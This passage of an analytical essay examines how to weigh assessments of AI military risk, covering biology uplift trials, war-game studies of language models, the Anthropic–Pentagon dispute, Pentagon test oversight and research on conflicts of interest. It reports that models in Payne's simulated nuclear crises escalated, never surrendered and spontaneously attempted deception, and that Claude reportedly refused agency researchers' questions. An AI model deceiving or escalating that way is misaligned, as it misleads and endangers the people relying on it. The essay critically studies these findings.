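Knowledge tests and laboratory studies also have different test subjects. In a typical knowledge test, an expert writes the questions and the model answers them, whereas a novice in a laboratory has to work out what to ask and then judge the answer. Two in five participants who had access to language models never uploaded a picture of their work for a model to examine. A model can therefore score highly on a knowledge test and still give a novice little help, though a trained biologist might get far more out of it.

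The definition of risk may matter most. Hong and colleagues estimated the average effect on novices, whereas a developer deciding on safeguards has reason to worry about the most capable person who might misuse its model. Suppose AI makes no difference to 99 people but lets the hundredth finish the whole sequence. The average would barely change, yet that one person could cause a catastrophe. The researchers acknowledge that their results may not be suitable for estimating the worst case. They also left out some difficulties a real attacker would face, such as buying materials and setting up a laboratory, so the trial could overstate the danger in that respect.

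Outsiders have little they can use to check a developer's biological findings, and even SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish its review. Anthropic reported on hands-on laboratory work in 2025, but Hong and colleagues list this among earlier studies that were very small, short or both.

An independent trial of current models would show whether the gap between test scores and laboratory results has narrowed. It should include a group that uses the 2025 models, because people's growing familiarity with chatbots could otherwise look like an improvement in the models. A group of trained biologists would show how much the results depend on the user's expertise. By a standard formula, the trial would need at least 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as in 2025, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. Governments or foundations could pay for it, and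 the publication board could exclude anyone from the industry. The trial would probably still depend on the developers for versions of their models without safety filters.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers who study battlefield use often have a language model play a national leader or adviser in an imaginary crisis and record whether its choices escalate the conflict, because they have nothing like a randomised trial of soldiers.

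*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) is an early study of this kind. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) summarises its finding that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Payne also describes a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues, in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China, and the framing of the scenario strongly affected their choices. These studies are useful history, but developers have since replaced the models tested several times.

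Payne, of King's College London, tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models played 21 games, with 329 turns in all, each commanding a nuclear-armed superpower against another model or a copy of itself. On every turn, each side wrote an assessment of the situation and a forecast of the opponent's next move. Both sides then moved at the same time, choosing a public signal and a private action that did not have to match. The possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

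No model ever gave in or withdrew, even under acute pressure, though some reduced the level of violence. Full strategic nuclear attacks were rare but occurred. Models responded to threats by escalating more often than by complying. Deadlines made a large difference. Against other models, Claude won all of its games without a deadline and a third of those with one, while GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and 75% with one.

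These percentages rest on very few games. Payne's totals imply that Claude played six games against other models without a deadline and six with one, and that GPT-5.2 played four without a deadline and eight with one. The reversal is striking enough to investigate, but it is not a sound basis for ranking the models.

The design also encouraged some of the behaviour Payne reports. He writes that the models attempted deception spontaneously, but they had to choose a public signal and a separate private action on every turn. Random accidents also replaced some chosen actions with more escalatory ones, but never with milder ones. Deception and escalation might be less common in a game without these features. Payne himself says that simulations are useful to strategists only if researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning.

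### Whether affiliation explains the differences

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, built a foreign policy benchmark with Scale AI, which sells language models to the Pentagon. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) reports what models recommended in scenarios about escalation, intervention and other issues. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2 72B recommended significantly more escalation than the others. The models also often recommended milder action for countries such as China and Russia than for the United States and the United Kingdom.

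The benchmark paper calls it "high risk" to use off-the-shelf models in important national security decisions, which is close to what the academics concluded. If affiliation determined the results, Scale would be expected to play down the danger in that paper.

That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the warning doesn't clearly harm Scale. The warning applies to models that nobody has adapted for national security tasks, and the paper recommends more specialised benchmarks and fine-tuning (further training) on those tasks. Scale builds such benchmarks, so an official who believed the paper might well hire the company. This interest could have influenced the recommendations more than it influenced the scores.

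The studies' methods explain their different findings better than the assessors' affiliations do. The benchmark compares models' recommendations across a set of scenarios, and Payne's results suggest that the comparison could change if the scenarios included a deadline. Payne used invented states, so his games could not reveal a bias for or against a real country. The studies also used different generations of models. A team with no contracts at stake could test the role of affiliation by running both designs on the same models.

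A greater weakness of all these studies is that they provide little evidence about what happens when an officer can question or overrule the model. Anthropic lists intelligence analysis and operational planning among the military uses of Claude, and an error in either could mislead a commander even if no model selects an escalatory action. The benchmark paper recommends experiments in which people and models make decisions together, which would be closer to actual use.

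### Anthropic's statement on autonomous weapons

In his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, published on 26 February 2026, Amodei refused to lift restrictions on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person's involvement. He considers such surveillance incompatible with democratic values, but his objection to the weapons was factual: frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough". He wrote that these weapons might prove critical to national defence, and that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable but the Pentagon had not accepted.

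Amodei had good reason to expect the refusal to be expensive. By his account, the Pentagon had already threatened to remove Claude from its systems, label Anthropic a supply chain risk, and force the change through the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that Anthropic has since claimed billions of dollars in lost business, though a company in a lawsuit has a reason to estimate its losses generously.

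However, Anthropic lost this money because of its refusal, and the Pentagon would probably have reacted the same way if Amodei had given only moral reasons. The claim about reliability was less damaging to Anthropic because it covered all frontier systems and so did not single out Claude as worse than its rivals. Still, a company that says its product would endanger troops and civilians cannot easily sell it for the same use a year later. The claim is therefore partly a statement against interest, though the refusal more clearly cost Anthropic something.

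The restrictions also predated the public dispute. Amodei says that neither use had ever been part of Anthropic's contracts with the Pentagon. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of a later court opinion, says that Anthropic had loosened its other terms for national security customers but kept these two. This makes it less likely that Amodei invented the concern to win public sympathy.

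A statement that goes against the speaker's interests is good evidence that he means it, but he can still be wrong. Amodei gave no error rate and mentioned no trial of Claude in a weapon. A reader can accept that Anthropic will not vouch for Claude in this role, but nobody will know how often the model would choose the wrong target until somebody tests it.

Foretek (2026), in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*, reports that a think tank aligned with President Trump has since used Anthropic's warnings about frontier AI against the company, citing them in court in support of the Pentagon. An AI company that describes its own technology as dangerous may therefore be harmed by doing so, in ways that sceptics who call such warnings marketing do not consider.

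### The Pentagon's side

On the day of Amodei's statement, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. ARY News' *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says* quotes him as asking only to use the model "for all lawful purposes". The Decoder's *Anthropic still won't give the Pentagon unrestricted access to its AI models* (2026) reports that a senior official had earlier told Axios that negotiating individual uses with Anthropic was impractical and that OpenAI, Google and xAI had been more willing to work with the department.

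The principle behind this position is reasonable. In a democracy the government answers for how its armed forces fight, and a commander should not have to wonder during an operation whether a supplier approves. Amodei also accepts that military decisions belong to the Pentagon. But if the Pentagon did not want the two uses, it would have lost little by accepting the restrictions. The dispute therefore seems to have been mainly about who decides, and Parnell's request did not depend on Claude being reliable enough for an autonomous weapon.

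Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, responded to the statement by calling Amodei "a liar" with a "God complex" (Fortune, 2026). He had given a more substantial reason in a November interview with CNBC, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development, which are the main business of many Pentagon suppliers.

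This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account. According to PPC Land, Amodei has said his two exceptions leave about 98 to 99% of potential uses open. The two men may be describing different documents, such as Anthropic's general terms of service and the special terms it offered the Pentagon. Both have a reason to describe the restrictions in a way that suits them, so the text of the terms would be better evidence than either man's summary.

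### What the courts decided

In March the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged both designations. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, struck down one of them. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that she called it "unlawful retaliation" and found no meaningful threat to national security in the company's products. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one, so the August ruling did not end Anthropic's exclusion.

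The law in the California case defines the risk as sabotage by an "adversary", whereas the law in the Washington case covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person", as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. The Washington majority therefore did not need to find that Anthropic meant any harm, but the dissenting judge thought the law did require hostile intent.

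The Pentagon's evidence concerned another kind of unreliability. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) says the government showed that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected to a potential operation as a breach of its terms. The Pentagon feared that people might die if the model refused to cooperate during active operations. Anthropic fears instead that a model will do the wrong thing when asked to act. The same system could fail in both ways, so a proper field test would measure both.

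Some of this evidence is weak. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), Anthropic later resolved the refusals, and the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government's version of Claude after deployment. The law firm advises contractors and openly regrets the ruling, but it is easy to verify whether the government dropped a claim in its own case.

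Michael overstated the appeals court's ruling when he told CNBC that it had "confirmed" that Anthropic is a supply chain risk. As Steptoe explains, the court asked only whether the Pentagon's decision was reasonable, and it resolved legal ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was at stake. The judges did not test Claude. For the same reason, Lin's ruling is not evidence that Amodei was right about autonomous weapons. She also left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude, as Popular AI (2026) notes in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*.

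Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed. If that is right, officers found Claude dependable enough for some wartime work while the department was calling it a risk. That use doesn't show whether Claude is dependable enough for weapons that fire without human involvement.

The dispute is still open. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to a rehearing because it had reversed similar rulings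 in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its contracts until the full court rehears the case and rules differently.

### The Pentagon's operational test office

Congress dealt with a similar problem of trust in 1983, when it created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) so that the people who build and buy a weapon would not be the only ones to judge it. Legislators were concerned that the armed services were not testing weapons adequately and that Congress was not getting the information it needed, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025). DOT&E oversees tests of major weapons and reports to Congress every year. *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the watchdog group Project On Government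 Oversight (POGO), explains that operational testing assesses whether a weapon will be useful in combat as well as whether it meets its technical specifications.

DOT&E does not depend on manufacturers for money, and it is separate from the services that buy the weapons. But it is part of the Pentagon, and the defence secretary can cut its staff, as Pete Hegseth did in a memo dated 27 May 2025. Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025) reports a cut from 94 employees to 30 civilians and 15 service members.

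Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), later counted the authorised civilian posts. The figures below come from GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), with totals added.

| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
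| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

By January the office had regained about a quarter of the posts it had lost. The cyber programme was almost back to its former size, but the land warfare programme had barely recovered.

Hegseth justified the cuts by writing in the memo that an internal review had found "redundant, nonessential, nonstatutory functions" that slowed the delivery of the best systems to the troops (The Washington Times, 2025). He expected to save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025). Sixty civilian posts cannot cost nearly that much, so most of the saving must come from elsewhere. Contractors are the most likely source, since POGO says the memo also ended the office's authority to hire the outside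 specialists who had filled gaps in its expertise.

Hegseth's argument has some basis, since the services run their own tests and a second layer of oversight can delay a weapon that soldiers need. Former officials told Defense One that the cuts might lower the quality of the office's second opinions but might not affect safety. Warren, a Democrat, wrote that the cuts would cost service members' lives. The former officials' more cautious assessment better fits what anyone could have known in 2025.

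Better evidence came a year later, when GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Staff told the auditors that they now had more programmes, programmes in unfamiliar fields, or both, and that this raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented faults. The halt of a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months. GAO works for Congress and gains nothing from a weapon's approval or rejection. Its main witnesses do have a stake, because staff have a reason to say that cuts to their own office went too far, but the staffing figures don't depend on their opinions.

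The office oversaw 265 programmes in 2024 but only 173 in 2025. GAO says several factors contributed, so the staff cuts may not explain all of the drop. A reader who learns that a weapon has passed the Pentagon's tests now has more reason to check whether DOT&E oversaw them.

Hegseth's choice of leader also bears on the office's independence. He put Carroll Quade, the Navy's deputy for test and evaluation, in temporary charge, according to Breaking Defense (2025). Quade had experience in testing, but he came from one of the services whose tests the office checks.

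In September 2026 Hegseth commissioned Project Meridian, a panel that advises on future military technology but does no testing. Its leaders include Elon Musk, whose company xAI holds a Pentagon contract, and Palmer Luckey, the founder of Anduril. International Business Times UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* reports that three watchdog groups, including POGO, have sued to make the panel follow federal rules on transparency and balanced membership. The non-profit that runs the project says taking part gives nobody an advantage in winning contracts, but that does not remove the conflict of interest.

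AI weapons could also bypass DOT&E. GAO reports that the services increasingly use a faster purchasing route, the middle tier of acquisition, and some DOT&E staff fear that the services could use it to avoid certain tests. AI projects suit a fast route because the models change every few months. GAO suggests that Congress consider explicitly requiring DOT&E to oversee programmes on this route. Without that requirement, the service that wants an AI weapon could decide how much to test it.

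## What experiments and reviews show about conflicts of interest

Congress created the Pentagon's operational test office on the assumption that people judge their own weapons too kindly. Researchers have tested similar assumptions, mostly in medicine and economics. Some have compared the conclusions of assessors with and without a conflict of interest. Others have measured how much readers' trust falls when they learn of a conflict. A conflict's effect on conclusions can differ from its effect on trust, because readers may distrust sound research or trust biased research.

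### Industry funding and drug trials

A funding effect is a statistical association between who pays for research and what it concludes. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review of 75 papers, provides the fullest evidence of one. It compared manufacturers' studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. The manufacturers' studies reported favourable results 1.27 times as often (95% interval 1.17 to 1.37) and favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). At that rate, if 50% of studies with other sponsors reported favourable results, about 64% of manufacturers' studies would. Only four papers had usable figures on harms, and the interval for their pooled ratio, 0.64 to 2.93, is too wide to show whether sponsors play down side effects.

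The manufacturers' studies did no worse on the usual checks of method, such as how researchers assigned patients to groups and whether they kept track of them. They did better on blinding, which keeps people from knowing who received which treatment. But their conclusions agreed with their own results less often. The reviewers inferred that sponsorship introduces a bias that standard checklists miss. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists ways they think this can happen, including how a sponsor frames the question, which results it publishes and how it words the conclusions. For example, a company could compare its drug with a weak dose of a competitor's in an otherwise well-run trial, which would still pass a standard checklist.

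Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, called this "definitive evidence" that industry funding biases results. That is a little too strong, because nobody assigned sponsors to studies at random. Companies may mainly fund trials of drugs they already expect to work, which would produce more favourable results without distorting any single trial. But that wouldn't explain conclusions that go beyond the results, so some bias seems likely.

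*The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* (Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 articles from leading medical journals on the same question. It reports odds ratios, which compare the odds that sponsored studies and other studies favour the manufacturer. The last column of the table converts these to percentages, assuming that half of the other studies favour the manufacturer.

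| Kind of research | Odds ratio | Sponsored studies that favour the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Observational studies | 22.4 | 96% |
| Studies of cost-effectiveness | 2.09 | 68% |
| Analyses that pool earlier meta-analyses | 1.37 | 58% |
| Randomised trials | 1.26 | 56% |
| All kinds | 1.39 | 58% |

The figure for observational studies is so far from the others that a few extreme studies may have produced it. The low figure for randomised trials is easier to believe. Barrios and colleagues suggest that researchers have less room to adjust a trial when they must register it and follow an accepted protocol, whereas a small change in assumptions can alter an estimate of cost-effectiveness.

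### Interests other than profit

Public bodies also seem to reach conclusions that suit them. Barrios and colleagues describe a study by Fabo and co-authors of research on quantitative easing, in which a central bank buys bonds to stimulate the economy. Every paper with a central bank employee among its authors found a significant effect on economic output, compared with half of the other papers. The average peak effect was 0.28 in the central bank papers and 0.11 in the others. Barrios and colleagues also cite Asatryan and co-authors, who found that government-financed projects estimated the economic benefit of public spending to be 33% larger than unfunded studies did.

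Central bank researchers who study quantitative easing are judging their employer's policy, even though the bank has no product to sell. A government office that tests a weapon its own department wants is in much the same position. Central bank economists may understand quantitative easing better than outsiders do, so expertise could explain part of the gap between the two groups' findings.

Nuclear weapons policy is the closest subject to AI military risk in this literature. Egeland and Pelopidas (2022) examined the funding of foreign policy think tanks and interviewed nuclear policy analysts and grant managers. They found that funding from organizations with a stake in nuclear weapons was common, and their interviewees described self-censorship. Interviews can uncover pressure that isn't visible in published reports, but they can't establish how often that pressure changed a conclusion.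 People with a grievance may also have been more willing to talk. A stronger test would compare what think tanks with and without such funding wrote about the same weapon.

### How readers respond to a disclosed conflict

In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012) asked 269 US specialists in internal medicine to read summaries of three invented drug trials. They randomly varied each trial's rigor and whether its summary named a drug company, the National Institutes of Health (NIH, a government agency) or no one as the funder. The odds that a physician would be willing to prescribe the drug were about half as high when the trial was company-funded as when it was NIH-funded (odds ratio 0.52). According to NEJM Clinician, the lead author in the company-funded version also had a financial tie to the company, so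 the experiment does not isolate the effect of funding.

In *Knowledge of ghostwriting and financial conflicts-of-interest reduces the perceived credibility*, Lacasse and Leo (2011) found a larger effect in a smaller sample. They gave 50 hospital clinicians an account of an invented antidepressant for children. In one version, the lead researcher took no industry money. In the other, he received about $100,000 a year from the manufacturer, and a medical writer who was not listed as an author had written the paper. The second version scored 11 points lower for credibility on a scale with a maximum of 35, and none of the ten physicians who read it would recommend the drug. Few real disclosures are this damning. Lacasse and Leo also disclose that they belong to a group that campaigns against misleading drug promotion.

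Disclosing company funding made almost no difference to how credible Dutch psychiatrists found a drug trial. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019) sent them a summary of an invented trial of an antipsychotic, and 395 completed the survey. The average credibility rating was 4.64 out of 10 when the summary disclosed company funding and 4.76 when it did not. The 95% interval rules out a fall of more than about half a point. The trial's result mattered more, with an average rating of 4.29 when the new drug outperformed an existing one and 5.10 when it did not.

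*Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* describes an experiment in which 354 general practitioners each read a summary of one of 75 real industry-funded trials. They were randomly assigned a version with no disclosure, one that named the funder, or one that gave both the funder and the researchers' conflicts of interest. The experiment found no evidence that disclosure had a large effect on the doctors' confidence, but it was designed to detect only a large effect. John and colleagues (2019) found no effect when they randomised whether a medical journal's peer reviewers saw authors' conflicts of interest.

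### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the difference probably comes from how noticeable the conflict was. Lacasse and Leo described it before the clinical findings. Tijdink and colleagues put the funding line at the bottom of the summary, as a journal would, and told participants only that the survey was about how psychiatrists evaluate research. NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) explains that Kesselheim's participants knew the trials were invented and that the study was about funding disclosures. People who know a study is about funding are likely to pay more attention to funding than people leafing through a journal.

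When Tijdink and colleagues later asked the Dutch psychiatrists whether a drug company can influence study results, their average agreement was 8 out of 10. Yet they had not applied this view to the summary they were given.

The choice of comparison also matters. Kesselheim's odds ratio of 0.52 compares company funding with NIH funding, and NIH funding is itself reassuring. The psychiatrists and general practitioners who saw no company disclosure saw nothing about funding, and a doctor may well assume that a company paid for any trial of a new drug. If so, doctors who saw the disclosure would have learned little from it.

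A study's partners and a scientist's politics also affect credibility. Besley, McCright and colleagues (2017), in *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships*, described a proposed study of trans fats to 526 Americans and randomly varied the partners among all 15 combinations of Kellogg's, Purdue University, a government health agency and a campaigning group. When Kellogg's was a partner, people expected the research to be less fair and so were less willing to treat it as legitimate. Two further experiments, one of them on genetically modified food, had similar results. Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024), in *Politicized Scientists*, showed 1,700 Americans fictional profiles of academics whose posts expressed different political views. Respondents found strongly Republican scientists 39% less credible than neutral ones and strongly Democratic scientists 11% less credible.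 Much of this penalty depended on the respondent's own party, so it is a poor guide to a scientist's reliability.

### Which conflicts cost the most trust

Barrios and colleagues compared many kinds of conflict in one survey of leading economists (18% of the 3,051 contacted responded), other economists (8% of 12,336) and a representative sample of 1,500 US adults. Each person read nine short descriptions of research findings, seven from economics and two from science, and rated how much they believed each one. They then learned of a conflict of interest and reported how it changed their trust. For the economics findings, trust fell by 28% on average according to the paper's abstract, and by about 30% according to its main text. The fall was larger among the public (34%) than among leading economists (25%).

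To calculate these averages, the researchers converted the phrases respondents picked into numbers, counting a conflict that "somewhat" undermined trust as a 20% fall and one that seriously undermined it as a 50% fall. When they asked the language model GPT-4 Omni to make the same conversion, it gave 50% and 75%. The survey is therefore better evidence of which conflicts people mind most than of how much trust they lose. The table lists some of the survey's results alongside similar arrangements among AI assessors.

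| What respondents learned | Change in trust | A similar arrangement in AI |
|---|---|---|
| The company that supplied the data could review the paper before release | −52% | OpenAI's right to approve METR's text on GPT-5.6 Sol |
| The company had waived that right | +12% | METR's right to publish without Anthropic's approval |
| The author was seeking a seat on a company board | −42% | An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer |
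| The author had taken consulting fees from an interested company | −40% | Accenture's paid work for Anthropic |
| The data were private and the result suited the industry | −27% | A reassuring result from a test that only the developer can run |
| The data were private and the result did not suit the industry | −13% | An unwelcome result from such a test |

Control over publication affected trust more than money did. A fee of $10,000 reduced trust by 37%, and one of $1 million by only 44%. Barrios and colleagues take this to mean that people suspect researchers of motivated reasoning, or unconsciously favouring a convenient answer, more than of selling their conclusions. The result is evidence of what readers suspect and doesn't show how bias arises.

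The 12% gain in trust from waiving the right of review came almost entirely from economists. The public's trust rose by 3%, which could easily be due to chance. METR's strong publication rights at Anthropic may therefore reassure specialists but do little to reassure anyone else.

Ordinary readers also gave authors little credit for statements against their own interest. One description was of a study on whether higher taxes help growth, by an author who had already written a book arguing that they do. Economists' trust rose by 4% when the study contradicted the book and fell by 5% when it agreed. The public's trust fell by 19% in both cases. Much of the public may likewise discount an AI developer's admission of an embarrassing fault as heavily as a boast, although the admission deserves more belief.

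Economists lost less trust in a study with a conflict of interest when it came from their own field. When they learned that a study of a trading strategy was by someone who had received $1 million in consulting fees from a company that used such strategies, financial economists reduced their trust by 15%, while specialists in industrial organisation, who study markets and competition, reduced theirs by 36%. For a study of supermarket mergers by a paid expert witness, the industrial organisation specialists reduced their trust by 23% and the financial economists by 39%. Before the disclosure, neither group had been more doubtful than other economists about findings in its own field, so the smaller reductions probably weren't just because they had already allowed for conflicts they knew about. They seem to have underestimated how far a conflict can bias their close colleagues. AI researchers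 who vouch for an evaluator they have worked with may make the same mistake.

### Whether readers discount by the right amount

Barrios and colleagues also modeled how much a conflict of interest should reduce readers' trust. In their model, a conflict turns a share of would-be null results into positive ones. In an example with 1,000 studies, half look for an effect that exists. Studies detect a real effect 80% of the time and report a false one 5% of the time, so they produce 400 true positive findings and 25 false ones. A reader can therefore be 94% confident that a positive finding is true. If a conflict turns half of the null results positive, the studies produce 450 true findings and about 262 false ones, and the reader's confidence should fall to 63%.

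A survey will record a smaller fall than this, because readers already suspect that some papers are conflicted. If they think 60% are, their confidence in a paper starts at about 76% and drops to 63% when they learn that it is conflicted, a fall of 16%. Barrios and colleagues define the conflict-of-interest discount as the full loss of trust relative to a paper known to have no conflict. They calculate it as r / (1 − λ(1 − r)), where r is the measured fall in trust and λ is the share of papers that readers expect to be conflicted.

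With an average fall of 28% and λ at 39%, the share of papers with conflicts that the researchers found in a leading economics journal, the discount is also 39%. The result is sensitive to λ. Chicago Booth's *Scholars' Conflicts of Interest Matter* reports the researchers' estimate that 65% of the journal's papers in a single year had conflicts under a broad definition. Using that figure raises the discount to 53%.

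To check whether readers' distrust is justified, Barrios and colleagues fit the model to the research on quantitative easing, which gives the 16% above. They compare this with the survey's 14.5% fall for an author who had been an expert witness for the US Department of Justice, and conclude that readers behave much as a rational person would.

The match is weaker than it looks. The paper attributes the 14.5% to a version of the question that did not mention the witness's pay, but elsewhere it gives 8% for that version and 21% for the version that did. The 14.5% is the average of the two. The model also assumes too little bias for this case, since it implies that 71% of central bank papers would find an effect, and all of them did. If a conflict turned every null result positive, trust should fall by 26%. Unless the central bankers knew more than the outsiders, readers probably make too little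 allowance for conflicts of interest in public bodies.

For drug trials, readers may err in the other direction, by losing too much trust. Suppose 60% of drugs work, so that independent trials with the same error rates come out positive half the time. Cochrane's ratio of 1.27 would raise the number of positive trials from 500 in 1,000 to 635, and confidence in a positive finding would fall from 96% to 81%, a relative fall of about 16%. In the survey, trust in the two science findings, one of which concerned a drug, fell by 42 to 44%. The comparison is rough because it relies on the researchers' conversion of phrases into numbers, but the gap is wide and their conversion was cautious.

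People may also distrust conflicted research more in a survey than in practice. In a study described by Barrios and colleagues, Leuz and co-authors examined more than 17,000 medical articles and found that disclosing industry ties made an article 7 to 16.5% less likely to be chosen by a programme that recommends research to family doctors. Barrios and colleagues suggest that the programme's staff may fear offending powerful authors, but a simpler explanation is that a survey about conflicts of interest makes people think about them more than they do at work. Barrios and colleagues themselves found no significant difference in citations between conflicted and other papers in two economics journals.

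### Rigorous studies and weak ones

Kesselheim told Medical Xpress (2012) that company funding lowered the confidence of the physicians in his study by a similar amount whether a trial was good or bad. The physicians still had much more confidence in the rigorous trials. According to the Petrie-Flom Center (2012), the researchers were concerned by the effect of funding and thought that a trial's rigour should be a primary determinant of its credibility.

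The physicians have a reasonable defence, because Cochrane found that company-funded studies look as rigorous as others but favour the sponsor more often. A reader therefore cannot rule out bias with a checklist. However, the pooled results from medicine suggest that sponsorship distorts randomised trials far less than studies that leave more to the researchers' judgement. A sensible reader would still discount a rigorous company-funded trial, but less than a loose one. The discount should shrink most when the sponsor's choices are limited, for example when the main measure is registered in advance and someone else selects the comparison.

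### When disclosure makes advice worse

Disclosure can also change what assessors report. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had people guess the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was high. These advisers gave even higher estimates when they had to disclose this incentive than when they didn't. The people they advised allowed for the conflict, but not by enough, so disclosure left them worse off.

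One explanation is that advisers feel free to exaggerate once they have disclosed a conflict of interest. Another is that they exaggerate because they expect the other person to discount their advice. Advisers in a laboratory game have no reputation to protect, so the effect may be weaker for an evaluator who wants to be believed in the future. The experiment is still a reason not to treat disclosure as a cure for conflicts of interest. Someone who commissions a report on AI would do better to remove the conflict than to rely on disclosure.

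### What carries over to AI military risk

Cochrane could look for a single direction of bias because a drug company nearly always wants its drug to look good. An AI developer, however, can gain from alarm about one ability and from reassurance about another. If half of developers' reports exaggerated the danger and half played it down, the average funding effect would be close to zero even though every report was biased. Researchers studying AI assessors would have to record which answer benefited the assessor on each question before comparing the assessors' conclusions.

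A comparable review of AI assessments would need far more material than is available. The medical reviews draw on many trials of similar products. In AI, two assessors seldom test the same version of a model under the same conditions, and the model is often obsolete before a third can test it. There is therefore no reliable estimate of the funding effect for developers, commercial testers or government institutes. Applying the ratio of 1.27 from medicine would give a false impression of precision.

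The lesson about room for judgement is easier to apply to AI. Sponsors of the Cambridge trial, which tested novices in a laboratory, had little influence over its headline figures. But a forecast of how AI will alter the balance of power between states involves dozens of choices that nobody registers in advance. If AI resembles medicine in this respect, an assessor's interests are a much stronger reason for caution about the forecast than about the trial.

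The experiments on readers are relevant to where evaluators place disclosures. METR opened its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol with the terms of its agreement with OpenAI. The METR and Redwood investigators admitted in a footnote that concern about future access had affected their drafting, and the Dutch results suggest that few readers would have taken a footnote into account. However, in the survey by Barrios and colleagues, a company's right to review the work reduced trust more than anything else, so an evaluator that discloses such a right at the top of its report may lose more credibility than a competitor that works under the same terms without disclosing them.

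### Polls on independent AI experts

Americans like the idea of independent AI assessment. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Fathom poll in which 56% of respondents would entrust independent subject matter experts with developing rules for AI, and 67% had a positive impression of independent verification organisations, the licensed private bodies that would check AI systems. Fathom promotes these organisations, so it had a reason to describe them attractively. Quinnipiac University, which has no such obvious stake, found in 2026 that 86% of Americans favoured mandatory independent safety standards for AI developers even if they slowed development. Kalkar and her co-authors also benefit from evidence of public demand, because they work for bodies concerned with evaluating AI.

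These answers measure support for an idea, and respondents could interpret "independent" however they liked. Someone who favours independent experts might not count an evaluator that the company chose, or might not notice who ran a particular test. To find out how much independence affects belief, researchers could give defence officials and members of the public the same report of a cyberattack test and randomly attribute it to the developer, a tester the developer paid, a government institute or a non-profit. They could also vary whether the result was alarming or reassuring, and whether the assessor's name appeared in the headline or in a note at the end. Participants should not know that the study is about conflicts of interest.

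## Deciding how much weight one assessment deserves

Interests and access matter because they affect how likely an assessor was to publish what it did. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief when new evidence arrives, lets a reader put a number on that effect. The reader estimates how probable the report was if its claim is true, and how probable it was if the claim is false. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. In odds form, the rule is:

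*odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio*

A ratio of 1 means the assessor was equally likely to publish the report either way, so the report is no reason to change one's mind. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) uses this ratio in *Experts* to work out how much a non-expert should learn from an expert's opinion. Nobody has measured these probabilities for any AI assessor, so the numbers in the example below are assumptions.

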